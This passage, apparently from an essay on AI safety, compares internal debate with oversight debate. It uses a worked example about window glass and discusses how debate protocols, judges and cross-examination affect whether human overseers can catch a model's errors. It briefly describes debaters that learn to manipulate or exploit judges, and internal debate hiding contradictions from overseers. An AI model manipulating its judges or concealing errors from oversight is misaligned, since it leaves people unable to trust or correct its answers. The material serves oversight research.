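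The defender writes that ordinary glass flows noticeably over three centuries, and also that the museum's Roman bottles have kept their shape for 1,800 years. The prosecutor points out that these claims conflict, and the defender replies that Roman glass must have been stiffer. The prosecutor also believes that glass flows, so it finds this plausible and withdraws the objection. The judge rules that the debate has resolved the conflict and that the panes are thicker because the glass flowed.

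The answer is still wrong, even though the debate succeeded by the measures described earlier. The model openly acknowledged its one internal contradiction and repaired it. Giving up either claim would have made the argument consistent, and the model gave up the implication of the bottles because all three roles gave more weight to the other claim, which was false. Forbidding the prosecutor to concede would have kept the objection in the debate, but the judge would still have weighed it against the same false claim.

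*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of this problem on a larger scale, in AI systems that do safety research. Shared weights, data and training methods may make their mistakes more correlated than those of human researchers. Training against human reviewers can also leave behind mostly the mistakes they are least likely to notice.

A human judge would help if she knew how people made old windows. But if she had learned the popular story at school, she would probably agree with the model. Irving and colleagues discuss the risk that no argument will persuade a judge who already believes the false answer. They suggest taking a majority vote among several people, giving more weight to those who judge well, and identifying questions on which human verdicts are unreliable.

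A judge with no opinion about glass could still look for evidence that the model doesn't have. She could measure other old windows, and if some panes were thicker at the top, that would count against the claim that glass flows. Her advantage would then come from access to the world, which she wouldn't get from reading the debate alone.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) reanalysed earlier research and found that simple oversight methods had probably worked well partly because people knew things the models didn't. As models learn more, human judges will have fewer such facts to contribute, so this advantage may shrink.

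Oversight debate could also fail on the museum's question if both debaters believed the story. Prover-estimator debate guarantees that training leads to right answers only for questions whose subclaims the AI can answer correctly. But a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to keep bringing up the bottles even if it believes that glass flows, because the judge might find them convincing. The prompted prosecutor's only reason to bring them up is its instructions.

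### Different judges for different purposes

| | Internal debate | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the system's own answer | Give people a verdict or a training signal they can rely on |
| Judge | An AI role, often the same model as the debaters | A human, or a weaker model in a human's place |
| Information gap | Usually none when one model plays every role | The debaters know more or can do more than the judge |
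| Incentives | Instructions, or a reward that may have nothing to do with winning | In theory, a reward for winning; in many trials, only instructions |
| Cost per question | Several model calls and no human time | Model calls and human time, possibly for many debates, but mainly during training |
| Failure modes | Shared errors, conceding a right answer, objections that mislead the judge | Obfuscated arguments, a biased judge, debaters that learn to manipulate the judge |
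| What a human sees | The answer, and a transcript if the system keeps one | The arguments, ideally down to one step that the human can check |

The judge in an internal debate can be more capable than the debaters, whereas human overseers may be less capable than the models they supervise. In Judgment-of-Thought, GPT-4o judged arguments by the weaker GPT-3.5. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested for oversight, the debater could solve 62.5% of the grid puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. A strong judge can make up for poor arguments by solving the problem itself, which is probably what GPT-4o did. A supervisor who needs debate because the problem is too hard can't do that, so the gains of Judgment-of-Thought aren't evidence that a weaker judge could supervise stronger models.

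When one model plays every role, the critic lacks the advantage over the judge that successful critics had in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. It may still notice mistakes because its instructions tell it to look for them.

### What internal debate can offer an overseer

Internal debate has the practical advantage that it can run on every question. If a system answers 10,000 questions a day and a person needs ten minutes to judge each debate, judging them all would take about 1,670 hours every day. Irving and colleagues expected this difficulty and proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. But the model could pick up the judges' biases, and debaters could learn to exploit its mistakes.

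The same paper also gives some support to debate without a human. Irving and colleagues suggest that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think, that strong models might do it without special training, and that trained agents could simulate debates to improve their answers during use. These uses only have to improve answers enough to justify the extra computation, even if they don't guarantee honesty.

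An overseer can also use transcripts to decide what to check. Someone who reads only one answer in a hundred could choose those in which the judge reversed an earlier ruling or the defender had to change a premise. In the museum case, an overseer might notice the remark about Roman bottles and ask for evidence that their glass was stiffer. This would work only if the system kept the transcript, and it would be less useful if the written exchange didn't reflect what had determined the answer.

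### Whether resolving contradictions hides mistakes

Contradictions are useful to people who supervise AI because they can reveal an error even when the supervisor doesn't know the right answer. Barnes and Christiano used this in a rule they called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that point. If the debater keeps changing what it meant, it will contradict its copy, and the opponent can show the judge both statements. Prover-estimator debate similarly rewards the prover for finding inconsistencies between the estimator's figures.

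An internal debate might remove contradictions that would have alerted a human overseer to an error. Suppose that a system gives 100 wrong answers, 40 of which contain a visible contradiction, and that an overseer reads every answer and notices every contradiction. She catches 40 errors and misses 60. Now suppose that an internal debate removes all 40 contradictions but corrects only 20 of those answers, leaving the other 20 consistent but still wrong. The system now gives only 80 wrong answers, but the overseer misses all of them, 20 more than she missed before.

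The result is different if she reads only a tenth of the answers. She then catches about four errors and misses 96 without the debate, but misses only 80 with it. With these figures, debate reduces the number of missed errors as long as she reads less than half of the answers. The danger is therefore greatest where people check answers closely, which is usually where mistakes matter most. Showing her the transcript would reduce this danger, because she could see which contradictions the roles had removed and how.

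None of the experiments described earlier tests whether internal debate makes the remaining errors harder for people to spot. Salimi and colleagues found more unresolved contradictions in traces that ended in wrong answers, which suggests that an overseer would lose some useful evidence if debate removed those contradictions. But Hegde found that many wrong traces follow a mistaken plan consistently, so they have no such contradictions for debate to remove.

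To test this directly, researchers would give people answers to the same questions in three forms: produced without internal debate, with only the debate's final answer, and with the debate's full transcript. They would then count how many wrong answers people trusted in each form. They should also vary how many answers each person has time to read.
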